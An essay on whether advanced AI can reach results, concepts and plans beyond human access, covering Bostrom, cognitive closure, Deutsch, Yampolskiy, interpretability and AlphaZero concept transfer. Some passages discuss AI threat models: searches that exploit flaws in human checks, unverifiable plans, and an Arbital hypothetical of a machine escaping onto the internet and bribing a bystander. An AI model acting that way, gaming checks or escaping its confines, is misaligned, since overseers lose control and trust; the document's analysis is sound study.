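# Whether advanced AI reaches things that people cannot, and what that would mean for power and autonomy

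## What it means for an AI to reach further than people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do many tasks better or faster than the people who built them. People disagree about how far that advantage can go. AI systems may only produce sooner and more cheaply what people would have produced anyway. Or they may gain access to facts, methods and courses of action that people cannot reach even with effort and good tools, much as people do things that no chimpanzee can do or understand. Many who expect such access also expect it to bring power over people who lack it, and over decisions that people now make for themselves.

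In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) illustrates the idea with gorillas. Humans' modest advantage in general intelligence over other animals compounded over generations into language, technology and complex social organisation, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom argues that if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

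That comparison combines two claims. The first, about access, is that an AI can achieve some results that people cannot achieve without it. The second, about power, is that such an AI, or the people who run it, could decide matters that everyone else cares about, and nobody else could prevent it. An AI could have access without power if, for example, it alone could compute some enormous number that nobody has a use for. Power doesn't require superior access either, since an army has power over civilians who know exactly what it can do.

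### Reach and exclusive reach

The reach of an agent x, written R(x, t), is the set of results that x can reliably bring about and truths that x can establish within a time t, using the tools x has. The time limit is necessary because an average person with unlimited scrap paper and unlimited time could carry out any computation that a superintelligent machine could. This follows from the Church–Turing thesis, the standard assumption that a simple step-following machine can compute anything computable. Bostrom sets this point aside because a person of modest ability could learn to follow the steps but would still never develop general relativity alone. The relevant comparison is between what agents can do with finite memory in a reasonable time.

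Exclusive reach is the part of the AI's reach that people lack when they work without that AI:

R(AI, t) ∖ R(people, t)

Whether an AI reaches further than people depends on which people it is compared with. Bostrom uses two baselines. The "human baseline" is a typical adult in a developed country with the usual information sources and technical aids, and the "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. An AI that designs a vaccine does something a typical adult cannot, but if a national laboratory can also do it, the AI has no exclusive reach against the civilization baseline. However, a single patient or voter facing an AI cannot draw on all of humanity's capability, so for that person the human baseline may be the relevant one.

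The words "without that AI" carry much of the weight. Coalition logic, a branch of logic that describes what groups can enforce, makes it possible to say how much. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, sets out the standard definition: a group can enforce a set of outcomes if its members have a joint strategy that guarantees an outcome in that set, whatever everyone outside the group does. It follows that a larger group can enforce everything a smaller group inside it can. The extra members can always guarantee the trivial result that something or other happens, and combining that guarantee with the smaller group's guarantee leaves the latter intact. Now put a person and an AI in one group. The pair can do whatever the AI can do, and the subtraction leaves nothing:

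R(AI, t) ∖ R(people with the AI, t) = ∅

If asking an AI counts as a human ability, as looking through a telescope does, then the AI no longer reaches anything that people cannot. But this holds only for people who can get the AI to act for them. If the company that runs the AI refuses some requests, the AI still reaches some things its users cannot, though fewer than if they had no access. If the company can withdraw the service, its customers can lose the extra reach they gained. If the AI itself will not cooperate, it and the person do not form a group with combined abilities. Whether people can reach what the AI reaches therefore depends on who controls it, and the gap may be as much between some people and others as between people and machines.

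The same logic gives a minimal link from access to power. If one group can enforce a result, everyone else acting together cannot enforce the opposite, because both could then act at once and produce a contradiction. Wang adds a stronger case, in which a group with "full control" of a question can bring about either answer, leaving everyone else in "full inability", able to secure neither. But a group can be in full inability without everyone else having full control. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and neither can force a match or a mismatch alone, though together they could arrange either. People could therefore lose the ability to settle some question without any AI having gained it.

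This form of coalition logic leaves out knowledge, which Wang reserves for future work. It counts a strategy as available if it exists, even if nobody knows it. Anyone standing at a locked safe "can" therefore open it, because some combination works. Reach also requires the agent to find the combination in time, and much of the difference between an AI and people would lie in their ability to do that.

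### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. He describes three forms it could take, each of which extends reach in a different way.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A person with a long enough life could eventually achieve anything it achieved by thought alone.

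A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom imagines a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. Such a collective does best on problems that divide into parts its members can solve and verify separately.

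It is less clear whether discovery grows with the number of researchers. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, one reader reported a count in which significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Another, who had published early experiments on graphene, replied that the easy experiments were gone and each new one was much harder than the last. Neither offered data that could decide between the two explanations, which have different consequences for machines. Bostrom expects identical copies of a program to share one goal and exchange memories directly, which would remove many organisational failures but would not help with a shortage of easy discoveries.

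Quality superintelligence, meaning a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, is the form most relevant to whether AI can reach things people cannot. Bostrom concedes that the notion is murky because nobody has experience of minds above the human range, and he reasons instead from animals and from people who lack a common ability. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and chimpanzees do not acquire complex language even with intensive training, so some features of the human brain's design must matter a great deal. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune but are otherwise normal, and there may be other talents that every human being lacks in the same way. The argument makes quality superintelligence conceivable but gives little idea how many useful talents humans lack, or how large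 the next step up would be.

Bostrom then distinguishes direct reach, which is what an intelligence can do with its present abilities, from indirect reach, which also includes what it can do after building further abilities or tools. Any form of superintelligence could in time build the other forms, so all three have the same indirect reach. Present-day humanity has it too, if it can eventually build a superintelligence of any sort. They differ in direct reach. Bostrom suggests that an office building full of hack writers would not produce *In Search of Lost Time*, and that there may likewise be intellectual problems that no number of ordinary minds could solve. He expects these problems to have many interlocking parts and no steps that anyone could verify one by one. He cannot list them, and thinks people may not be intelligent enough even to conceive of some of them.

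Because AI and people have nearly equal indirect reach, the question to debate is how long each would take. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the research organisation Epoch AI recommends estimating how long a specified AI would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need, and complains that almost nobody does so. Without such an estimate, "a superintelligence could do it" may be true in a sense that also applies to people.

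### Finding, checking, understanding and using

Four kinds of access to a result matter here: finding it, checking it, understanding it and using it. A person can have one kind and lack another. A student who follows a textbook proof understands a result she would never have found. Airline passengers use an aircraft whose stress calculations they could not check. A poor town may find, check and understand a good design for a flood barrier but lack the money to build it. Mathematicians can have a proof that a computer program has verified line by line and still not understand why the theorem is true.

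Finding an answer can take far longer than checking it. Suppose a problem has 10^12 (a million million) possible answers, only one is right, and testing a wrong answer reveals nothing about where the right one is. A person who tests one answer per second, without sleep, would need up to about 31,700 years to find the right one. A machine that tests a billion per second would need at most 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and the person could then check its answer in one second.

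This gives the machine an enormous lead over one person with a pencil, but not exclusive reach in the sense defined above. An ordinary computer could run the same search without AI, and a million people who divided the list among themselves would finish in under twelve days. Speed alone is also not enough for much longer lists. The same machine would need about 32 trillion years to check 10^30 candidates. To do better, the searcher has to notice some structure in the problem that rules out most candidates without checking them. A mind of higher quality could help by finding that structure, but intelligence is no help if the problem has none.

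The example also assumes a perfect check. A reader commenting on *AGI Ruin* (2022), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, pointed out that people can trust the result of an arbitrarily large search if the check is perfect, but not if it has any flaw, because the searcher may have gone through an unimaginable number of candidates to find one that wrongly passes.

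The ability to check answers is less useful against a powerful searcher than among equals. If a check wrongly passes one bad candidate in a million, someone who applies it to a dozen proposals from colleagues will almost never accept a wrong one. But if a machine searches 10^12 candidates and only one is right, about a million wrong answers will also pass. If the machine stops at the first candidate that passes, the chance that it has found the right answer is about one in a million. A search that aims for whatever passes the check, whether or not it is right, can do even worse.

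### Options that people cannot foresee

In the search, people at least knew what all the options were, which they seldom do outside puzzles. A rich domain is one that is too large and irregular for people to search fully, and whose known rules do not let them say for certain what is impossible. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed much of the AI material, gives a practical test of whether a domain is rich, which is whether more computing power keeps yielding better solutions.

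An AI can't outdo a competent person at tic-tac-toe. Two players can fill the board in at most 362,880 orders, and anyone who has learned the basic strategy can hold a perfect player to a draw. A cleverer agent may also do no better than a person at finding a single right answer among far too many wrong ones when there are no hints. Engineering, medicine, politics and human psychology fall between these extremes.

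People cannot anticipate what a capable agent will do in a rich domain by thinking through its options, because they can neither imagine nor effectively search all of them. This is called cognitive uncontainability, and the usual illustration is chess. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as it did. A novice playing a chess program can be nearly certain of losing without knowing how it will happen. But the novice knows every rule the program uses, can recognise checkmate when it comes, and with patience can work out why each defence would have failed.

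Surprise on its own is poor evidence of superior intelligence. Arbital also notes that a program may surprise people by searching possibilities they handle badly, while being less competent than they are overall. Many anecdotes about algorithms finding odd solutions fit this description.

A strongly uncontainable agent goes further. It knows facts that people do not, and can use them to build strategies that people would not recognise as working even if they saw the plan in advance. The standard example is cooling a house in the 10th or 11th century. The householder understands the problem and can think of good answers, such as moving somewhere cooler or channelling water from a nearby river past the walls. But even a perfect blueprint of an air conditioner would give him no reason to expect cold air, because he does not know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature, or that electricity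 can drive a compressor.

The words "in advance" matter in that example, because the householder feels the cold as soon as someone runs the air conditioner. He can then check that it works and use it, although he could not have found the design himself and does not understand it. Being able to check afterwards may be enough for a device that he can safely switch on and off. It is much less useful for a plan whose effects are large, slow or irreversible, because nobody can check the plan until it has been carried out.

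Building on such cases, Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot inspect the outputs of an artificial general intelligence and tell whether the consequences will be good, because those outputs take effect through the real world, a huge domain that people only partly understand. He also claims that an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than people in that domain. This claim seems too strong when the goal is an answer that can be checked exactly, as in the search for one winning candidate. It is more convincing for actions, because no one can list all their side effects in advance.

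Uncontainability also varies by domain, and a domain may be richer than it looks. No intellect can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe on paper, but the rules limit only the moves on the board. Arbital's entry describes a hypothetical computer that uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

### How far ignorance should count

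Those who expect AI to become strongly uncontainable rely partly on how little people know about certain domains, especially human psychology. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky cites optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and the afterimages that follow a strong light as signs that the brain contains regularities people do not understand. He concludes that people should expect to lose to strategies whose workings they could not follow even if they saw them. His examples support the premise better than the conclusion. Illusions show that known stimuli can have surprising effects on people. An effect that let an outsider steer someone's considered decisions would have to go far beyond that, and the examples don't show how far.

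The other argument for it is historical. People in the 10th century could not have set an upper limit on the technology of the 20th, although people in both centuries had the same brains. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know the true and complete laws of the universe. This argument is hard to dismiss, and it requires only superior knowledge, not superior minds. But it doesn't explain how people gained the later knowledge, which took hundreds of years of experiment as well as thought.

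By contrast, people do seem to know some domains well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry with great precision and can derive them from the behaviour of molecules. They can say with confidence that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. This limit holds because chemical reactions leave the nuclei of atoms unchanged. A particle accelerator can change nuclei, and does make gold in minute amounts. A well-founded limit of this sort therefore applies only to a particular means, and an agent with other means may still achieve the same end.

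A weaker argument against sweeping surprises comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe is old and vast yet shows no sign of other civilisations. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, the absence of visitors would be harder to explain, so their absence counts slightly against such physics. How much it counts depends on whether other civilisations exist, because if there are none, the absence of visitors is not evidence about what an advanced one could do.

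These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different domains. Someone can believe both that no intelligence, however advanced, could break the conservation laws of physics and that nobody knows the limits of persuasion.

### Gaps that close and gaps that do not

The phrase "people cannot reach it" also covers gaps of very different importance, some of which are temporary. The 11th-century householder lacked physics, but people of the same natural ability later learned it, and a child from that century who grew up today could become a refrigeration engineer. A discovery that only an AI has made this year may be in textbooks in ten years, or people may reach it independently but more slowly. A temporary gap can still decide who wins a war or controls a market if it lasts long enough.

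Other gaps are practical. A person could in principle test 10^12 candidates by hand, or simulate a machine step by step on paper, but no one will live long enough to finish. Better tools and more helpers can greatly narrow these gaps, so the AI should be compared with people who have every tool except that AI.

A gap is permanent if no amount of time, teaching or help would close it for a human mind. Air conditioners are not evidence of permanent gaps, since people invented them. Bostrom speculates that there may be problems people could not even conceive of, and if such problems exist, they would be an example of a permanent gap. The same result may involve more than one kind of gap. People might be unable to find an answer themselves, a gap that closes as soon as the AI publishes it, but then take generations to understand the answer, or never understand it.

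## Whether anything is beyond human understanding in principle

Whether any gap between AI and people could be permanent depends on whether the human mind can understand everything there is to understand. If it can't, people might never understand some of what an AI discovers, however patiently the AI explained it.

### The argument from other animals

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls such a limit cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real, just as ultraviolet light is real although people can't see it. McGinn borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they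 are not.

The argument that people face mysteries too has three premises:

1. Human minds are finite and are products of evolution.
2. The minds of other animals are closed to many truths.
3. Nothing marks out human minds as the exception.

It follows that human minds are probably closed to some truths as well.

The astronomer Martin Rees (2010) argues in *In the beginning* that human brains have changed little since people's ancestors lived on the African savannah, and that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond them as Einstein's ideas are beyond a chimpanzee. He expects people to meet this limit first in very complex systems, above all their own brains, and only later in cosmology. In Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, he says a science could stop because scientists had finished it, as they might finish atomic physics, or because they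 had reached the limit of what their brains can grasp. It could be hard to tell which had happened, because discoveries would stop in both cases.

Everyone in this debate accepts that human minds are finite, but that alone does little to show that anything is beyond human understanding in principle. Arithmetic contains infinitely many truths, and people will never get round to most of them, yet a schoolchild can follow the proof that there are infinitely many primes. The argument for a limit in principle needs concepts that a finite mind cannot form, not just more facts than it can store.

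Evolution doesn't settle the matter either. Natural selection did not shape human brains to understand quantum mechanics, but people discovered it anyway, which Rees himself calls remarkable. The induction from animals' limits to people's is only as strong as the similarity between them, and no other animal can write. If understanding a theory depends on something only people have, such as a language in which they can state and criticise explanations, the failures of chimpanzees are weak evidence of human limits.

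McGinn claims only that complete openness "is not guaranteed for human beings" and that nobody should expect it. Human thought must follow some principles, and it is a substantial claim that those principles allow people to solve every problem they can pose. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* ("Cognitive closure remains open"), replies that the closure thesis is an intuition and not an argument, as McGinn acknowledges, and that it fits badly with intellectual history.

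In his paper, McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never conceive of atoms, but it might notice that the behaviour of matter needed explaining and remain baffled for ever. The 17th-century philosopher John Locke believed that people were in much the same position, and concluded that the true science of matter was beyond them. McGinn grants that Locke now looks wrong, so even deep and well-argued bafflement is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

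McGinn's candidate for a mystery is how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain it, but that people cannot form the concept of that property. People can observe their conscious states through introspection, but not how those states depend on the brain. He also points out that someone born blind cannot form the concept of seeing red, and that nobody can conceive what echolocation is like for a bat. But a blind physicist can learn optics, and zoologists can explain how echolocation works. These cases are therefore much better evidence that people cannot conceive of certain experiences than that they cannot understand certain theories.

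### Deutsch's reply

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, he based this on the universality of computation. Explanations consist of knowledge, which is a kind of information, and physical objects can process information in only one basic way, the computation that Alan Turing described. A universal computer can carry out any such computation with the right program, and Deutsch holds that the brain is a universal computer. He concludes that a human mind can differ from an alien or an AI only in speed, memory and knowledge.

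People have extended their memory with writing and their speed with computers, and language lets many of them work on one problem together. Deutsch expects brain implants to take this further.

Deutsch considers the objection that an alien might have special hardware, missing from human brains, for certain concepts in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Any such hardware would itself be a computer that exchanged signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so a person fitted with it could have those concepts too.

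Chimpanzees are harder for Deutsch to explain than he allows. When Harris asked why nobody can teach quantum computation to a chicken, Deutsch answered that it lacks memory and the right knowledge, including the knowledge of how to learn a language. He guessed that a chimpanzee's brain could hold that knowledge, but that only surgery on a minute scale could put it there. If so, an animal can have a universal computer for a brain and still be unable to learn physics from any teacher. The human advantage must then lie in the program that human brains run, and Deutsch needs the further claim that this program has no gaps of its own, which the theory of computation does not establish. A more capable being could believe that human brains, like chimpanzee brains on Deutsch's account, have room for a concept that only surgery could put there.

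Deutsch has evidence that programs matter more than brains. For most of human existence, people with the same capacities as today's made almost no progress, and he blames cultures that suppressed criticism. When some societies learned to tolerate it, the same kind of brain produced modern science. Patel pressed him on differences between living people. In one survey, more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, at which people cannot total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that a limit affecting so many must come from what they have learned and wanted to learn. Patel then cited a correlation of 0.8 between the IQ scores of identical twins raised by different families. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified feature of the twins' treatment might explain it, which is possible but does not yet explain the correlation. Still, such scores measure what people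 can do when tested, and a claim about what they could ever learn is much harder to test.

Deutsch also accuses believers in permanent limits of returning to the supernatural. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science writer John Horgan answers that biology describes people as animals that natural selection shaped for reproduction, and that it is less scientific to deny this. The accusation doesn't fit McGinn, who insists that the property he thinks people cannot grasp is natural.

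Horgan's other example suggests that understanding may fade gradually. Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict experiments with great accuracy, yet disagree about what it implies about the world. Deutsch thinks the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens in some universe, makes sense of the theory, but few of his colleagues find it compelling. People might still be able to use and check their best theories while understanding less of what those theories mean.

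### Whether carrying out a computation is enough

Rees (2014) answers the argument from computation in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, whose title is the belief he wants scientists to give up. He argues that something can be computable without anyone being able to grasp it. A person who has learned some geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody can picture the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape, from the short rule that generates it, although an ordinary computer draws it easily. Rees adds that scientists would not learn why waves break from a machine that could solve the equations of quantum physics for every atom in a breaking wave. They explain it using concepts such as turbulence, which don't refer to atoms.

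Long multiplication shows the same difference on a small scale. A child can follow the rules and get the right product without knowing why the method works. A child who knows why can also spot mistakes, take a shortcut when one number is 100, and adapt the method to other bases. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following a rulebook. Even if the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, the man doesn't. Similarly, someone could work through an AI's reasoning on paper, one operation at a time, and reach its answer without understanding the reasoning.

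Deutsch can accept this, because his claim doesn't depend on people using paper. If people added enough memory and speed to their own minds, the new computation would be part of their thinking, and they would understand the idea as the alien or the AI does. This reply seems right if understanding is a computation, as Deutsch believes. But people with the brains they have now might never grasp the idea, even if their enhanced descendants could.

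Timing matters for the same reason. Harris pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that it would have to do one year of thinking before it did 20,000, and that the technology behind each increase in speed would also provide add-ons for human brains. Harris wondered whether linking brains to computers might be harder than building superhuman AI, which Deutsch thought a bit implausible. So far, AI has advanced much faster than any technology for enlarging human thought.

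Finite memory and finite lives raise a related doubt. Deutsch supposes, for the sake of argument, that a brain holds about 100 gigabytes and an alien's idea takes up a terabyte. As plain text, a terabyte is roughly 170 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 1,900 years to finish it. Two thousand people could split the reading and finish in a year, but each would have read only a two-thousandth of it.

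Deutsch doesn't deny such limits. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker (*David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*), he called his own computer a very good approximation to a universal machine. It has finite memory and will eventually break, but that makes no difference to a task that fits within its limits. On this account, people can understand any explanation that is short enough, which leaves open how many important explanations are too long. When Patel suggested that the universe itself might allow only a finite amount of computation, Deutsch said that people would still be free to choose what to use it for. He can therefore maintain that people could understand any subject, but not that they would have time to understand them all.

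### Yampolskiy's argument about AI decisions

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that human understanding of advanced AI has permanent limits. His first claim, unexplainability, is that for some of an advanced system's decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no person could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

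He begins with a practical difficulty. Suppose a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers set during training, uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that listed all 100 facts and every number in the network would be useless to the applicant. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result. But an incomplete explanation can still be true and useful. For example, it might tell the applicant that paying off one debt would have reversed the decision.

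Yampolskiy then turns to theory, starting with data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation must be shorter than the full record of a decision and lose nothing relevant, some decisions will have no explanation. The counting is correct, but it doesn't show that the decisions of useful AI systems are among the strings that can't be shortened. A network that succeeds on cases it wasn't trained on must have picked up regularities, which make compression possible. A string can also be easy to understand even if it can't be shortened, as with a list of 20 coin tosses.

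Yampolskiy next compares people to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and gets a simplified or false answer. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be similar or larger, and suggests that people could not understand concepts requiring an IQ above 250 because nobody has ever scored that high. However, IQ scores compare people with one another and do not measure the difficulty of ideas. Five-year-olds also grow up and learn the full answer, so the comparison gives no reason to think the gap is permanent.

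Automata theory, which classifies simple computing machines by what they can recognise, shows that machines with bounded memory have limits that machines with unbounded memory do not. This does not separate people from AI, because every AI has bounded memory too. A finite-state machine, for example, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. If it has ten states, it cannot keep track of brackets nested up to ten deep, because it would need eleven states to tell the depths from zero to ten apart. A machine with unlimited extra memory can count to any depth. Yampolskiy likens people to weaker machines and superintelligence to stronger ones, then shifts from a theoretical limit to a practical one by saying that people will fail "in practice" even if, given infinite time, they belong to the same class.

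Yampolskiy's last theoretical argument uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some true statements can't be proved from it. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching may not preserve their meaning. Even if it did, an AI could not prove those statements from the same axioms either, so the theorem gives it no advantage over people. A complete record of a program's run also proves that the program produced its output, so only the claim that the output was right could lack a proof.

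Some explanations may still be too long for people to read in practice, which is an important limit. Yampolskiy says that a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent had three possible replies each time, the full demonstration would cover 177,147 lines of play. Each line would be easy to follow, but few people would read them all.

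### The conjecture that no important concept is alien

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how neural networks produce their outputs, need at least some of what they find to make sense to them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this need into an explicit conjecture. Let C_M be the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H the set that people understand. The concepts only the machine has are then C_M ∖ C_H. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Any that they could never learn are "alien concepts", C_A:

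C_A ⊆ C_M ∖ C_H

The strong principle of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, and the weak principle that they can understand most of it. Under both, people may take as much time as they need and use concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare explanatory optimism to Deutsch's universality but don't argue that it is true. They say their field depends on it, and that a convincing case against even the weak principle should make researchers reconsider their direction.

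The conjecture also covers only intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave that term for others to define, and nobody has yet done so. If the definition included only minds that people can understand, the conjecture would be trivially true.

Explanatory optimism and Yampolskiy's claims are more compatible than they look. Yampolskiy asks for complete accuracy, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that researchers can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. People might be able to learn every concept that matters to how a large network behaves, even if nobody ever fully explains it.

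### New words for machine concepts

Some machine concepts may seem alien only because people have no word for them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words. Its method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary as a new list of numbers and trains only those numbers. People can then use the word in ordinary requests. The paper introduces words for the length of responses, their variety, and what the model itself treats as a good response.

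Hewitt and colleagues state that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. A useful new word has to refer to something just beyond what people already grasp, close enough for them to learn with help. The proposal is therefore best suited to concepts near the human ones and would help least with any that were truly alien. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. Yet they allow that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, which is close to explanatory optimism.

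A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked models to describe in plain language what their new words meant. The researchers tested a description by putting it into a model's prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the intended effect. This is a good check on whether a description works, but many of the words stood for things people already understand, such as flattery or incorrect answers. The researchers also found "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that affect a model's behaviour in similar ways. A person can use such a word and check its effect without understanding why it works, though nothing suggests that this gap in understanding is permanent.

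### What would count as evidence

Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could prove his own view wrong. He argues that any claim of a permanent limit on human understanding is a bad explanation, because someone could make the same claim about anything. He accepts limits that come with reasons. For example, mathematicians have shown that no general method can settle certain questions. If the laws of physics contained such a question, he thinks people could still understand the laws, although they could not calculate every prediction. The opposing view, that some concepts are closed to people, is just as hard to refute, because its supporters can say that any concept people learn was never one of the closed ones.

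Experiments could still make one view more likely. Suppose an AI uses some concept to succeed on new cases, and other AI systems can learn it from examples and explanations. Researchers could try to teach it to able people and test them on new cases, giving some of them more time, more helpers and better tools for storing and arranging information. If Deutsch is right that people lack only speed, memory and knowledge, those with more help should do better. If neither the extra help nor years of improved teaching made a difference, closure would become more plausible, especially if someone could explain what feature of human thought prevented understanding.

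Four leading chess grandmasters learned concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero. This is a little evidence that people can understand what advanced AI discovers, but the researchers deliberately looked for concepts they could teach, so we can't estimate from their success how many they could not.

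## What machines know or do that people cannot: chess, medical images and fast markets

An AI can surpass people by using concepts they lack, detecting signals they miss, or acting before they can. Researchers have measured each of these advantages in narrow systems, many of them older than today's large language models. In several cases they have also measured how much of the advantage people could recover.

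### Machine-only knowledge in chess

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program started with the rules of chess but no human games, and became stronger than any person by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first version 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had learned anything that the best human players didn't know.

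They compare what people know with what the machine knows, much as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do with concepts. People and the machine share some knowledge, people alone have some, and the machine alone has the rest. Machine-only knowledge is useful knowledge encoded in an AI system that no person has yet.

A chess program could beat every human player using only concepts that every club player knows, by calculating further ahead. Schut and colleagues therefore exclude raw computing power from their definition of superhuman knowledge. They count both new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge, so a discovery in their sense may be an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas.

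Chess programs share much of their knowledge with people. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could detect many human chess concepts in the program's network, although it was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive its best play. The lower accuracy suggests that the deeper layers no longer represent familiar concepts in a familiar form, but it does not show whether anything new has replaced them.

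### How the researchers extracted concepts

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a list of weights, v, that gives every position a score. To find one, they used AlphaZero's search, which explores possible continuations and ranks them. They took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it rejected, and looked for weights that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step t:

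v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. In a network with only three activations, the preferred line might give (2, 5, 1) and the rejected one (2, 3, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) would then give them scores of 5 and 3, so whatever the second activation represents may be a reason for the choice. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those the researchers reversed the inequality.

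Many sets of weights can satisfy such a condition. The method selects the set whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero. It also compares the preferred line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves.

A concept found this way might still be useless or apply to only one position. To test whether it could be taught, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained this version on some of the examples and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lessons from a stronger player might help. It improved much more when trained on the concept's examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

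The test of novelty compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and positions from the grandmasters' games in 7,857, so AlphaZero's play seemed to contain something that the grandmasters' play did not. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main patterns in each set of games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately than the grandmasters' patterns, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the earlier test and 17 or 18 also passed the test of novelty.

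Passing the novelty test is good evidence that a concept is rare in grandmaster play, but it can't prove that nobody knew it, because a player may understand an idea and seldom get the chance to use it.

### What four grandmasters learned

The human experiment involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, without any explanation or name for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

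| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The fourth player's published improvement of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

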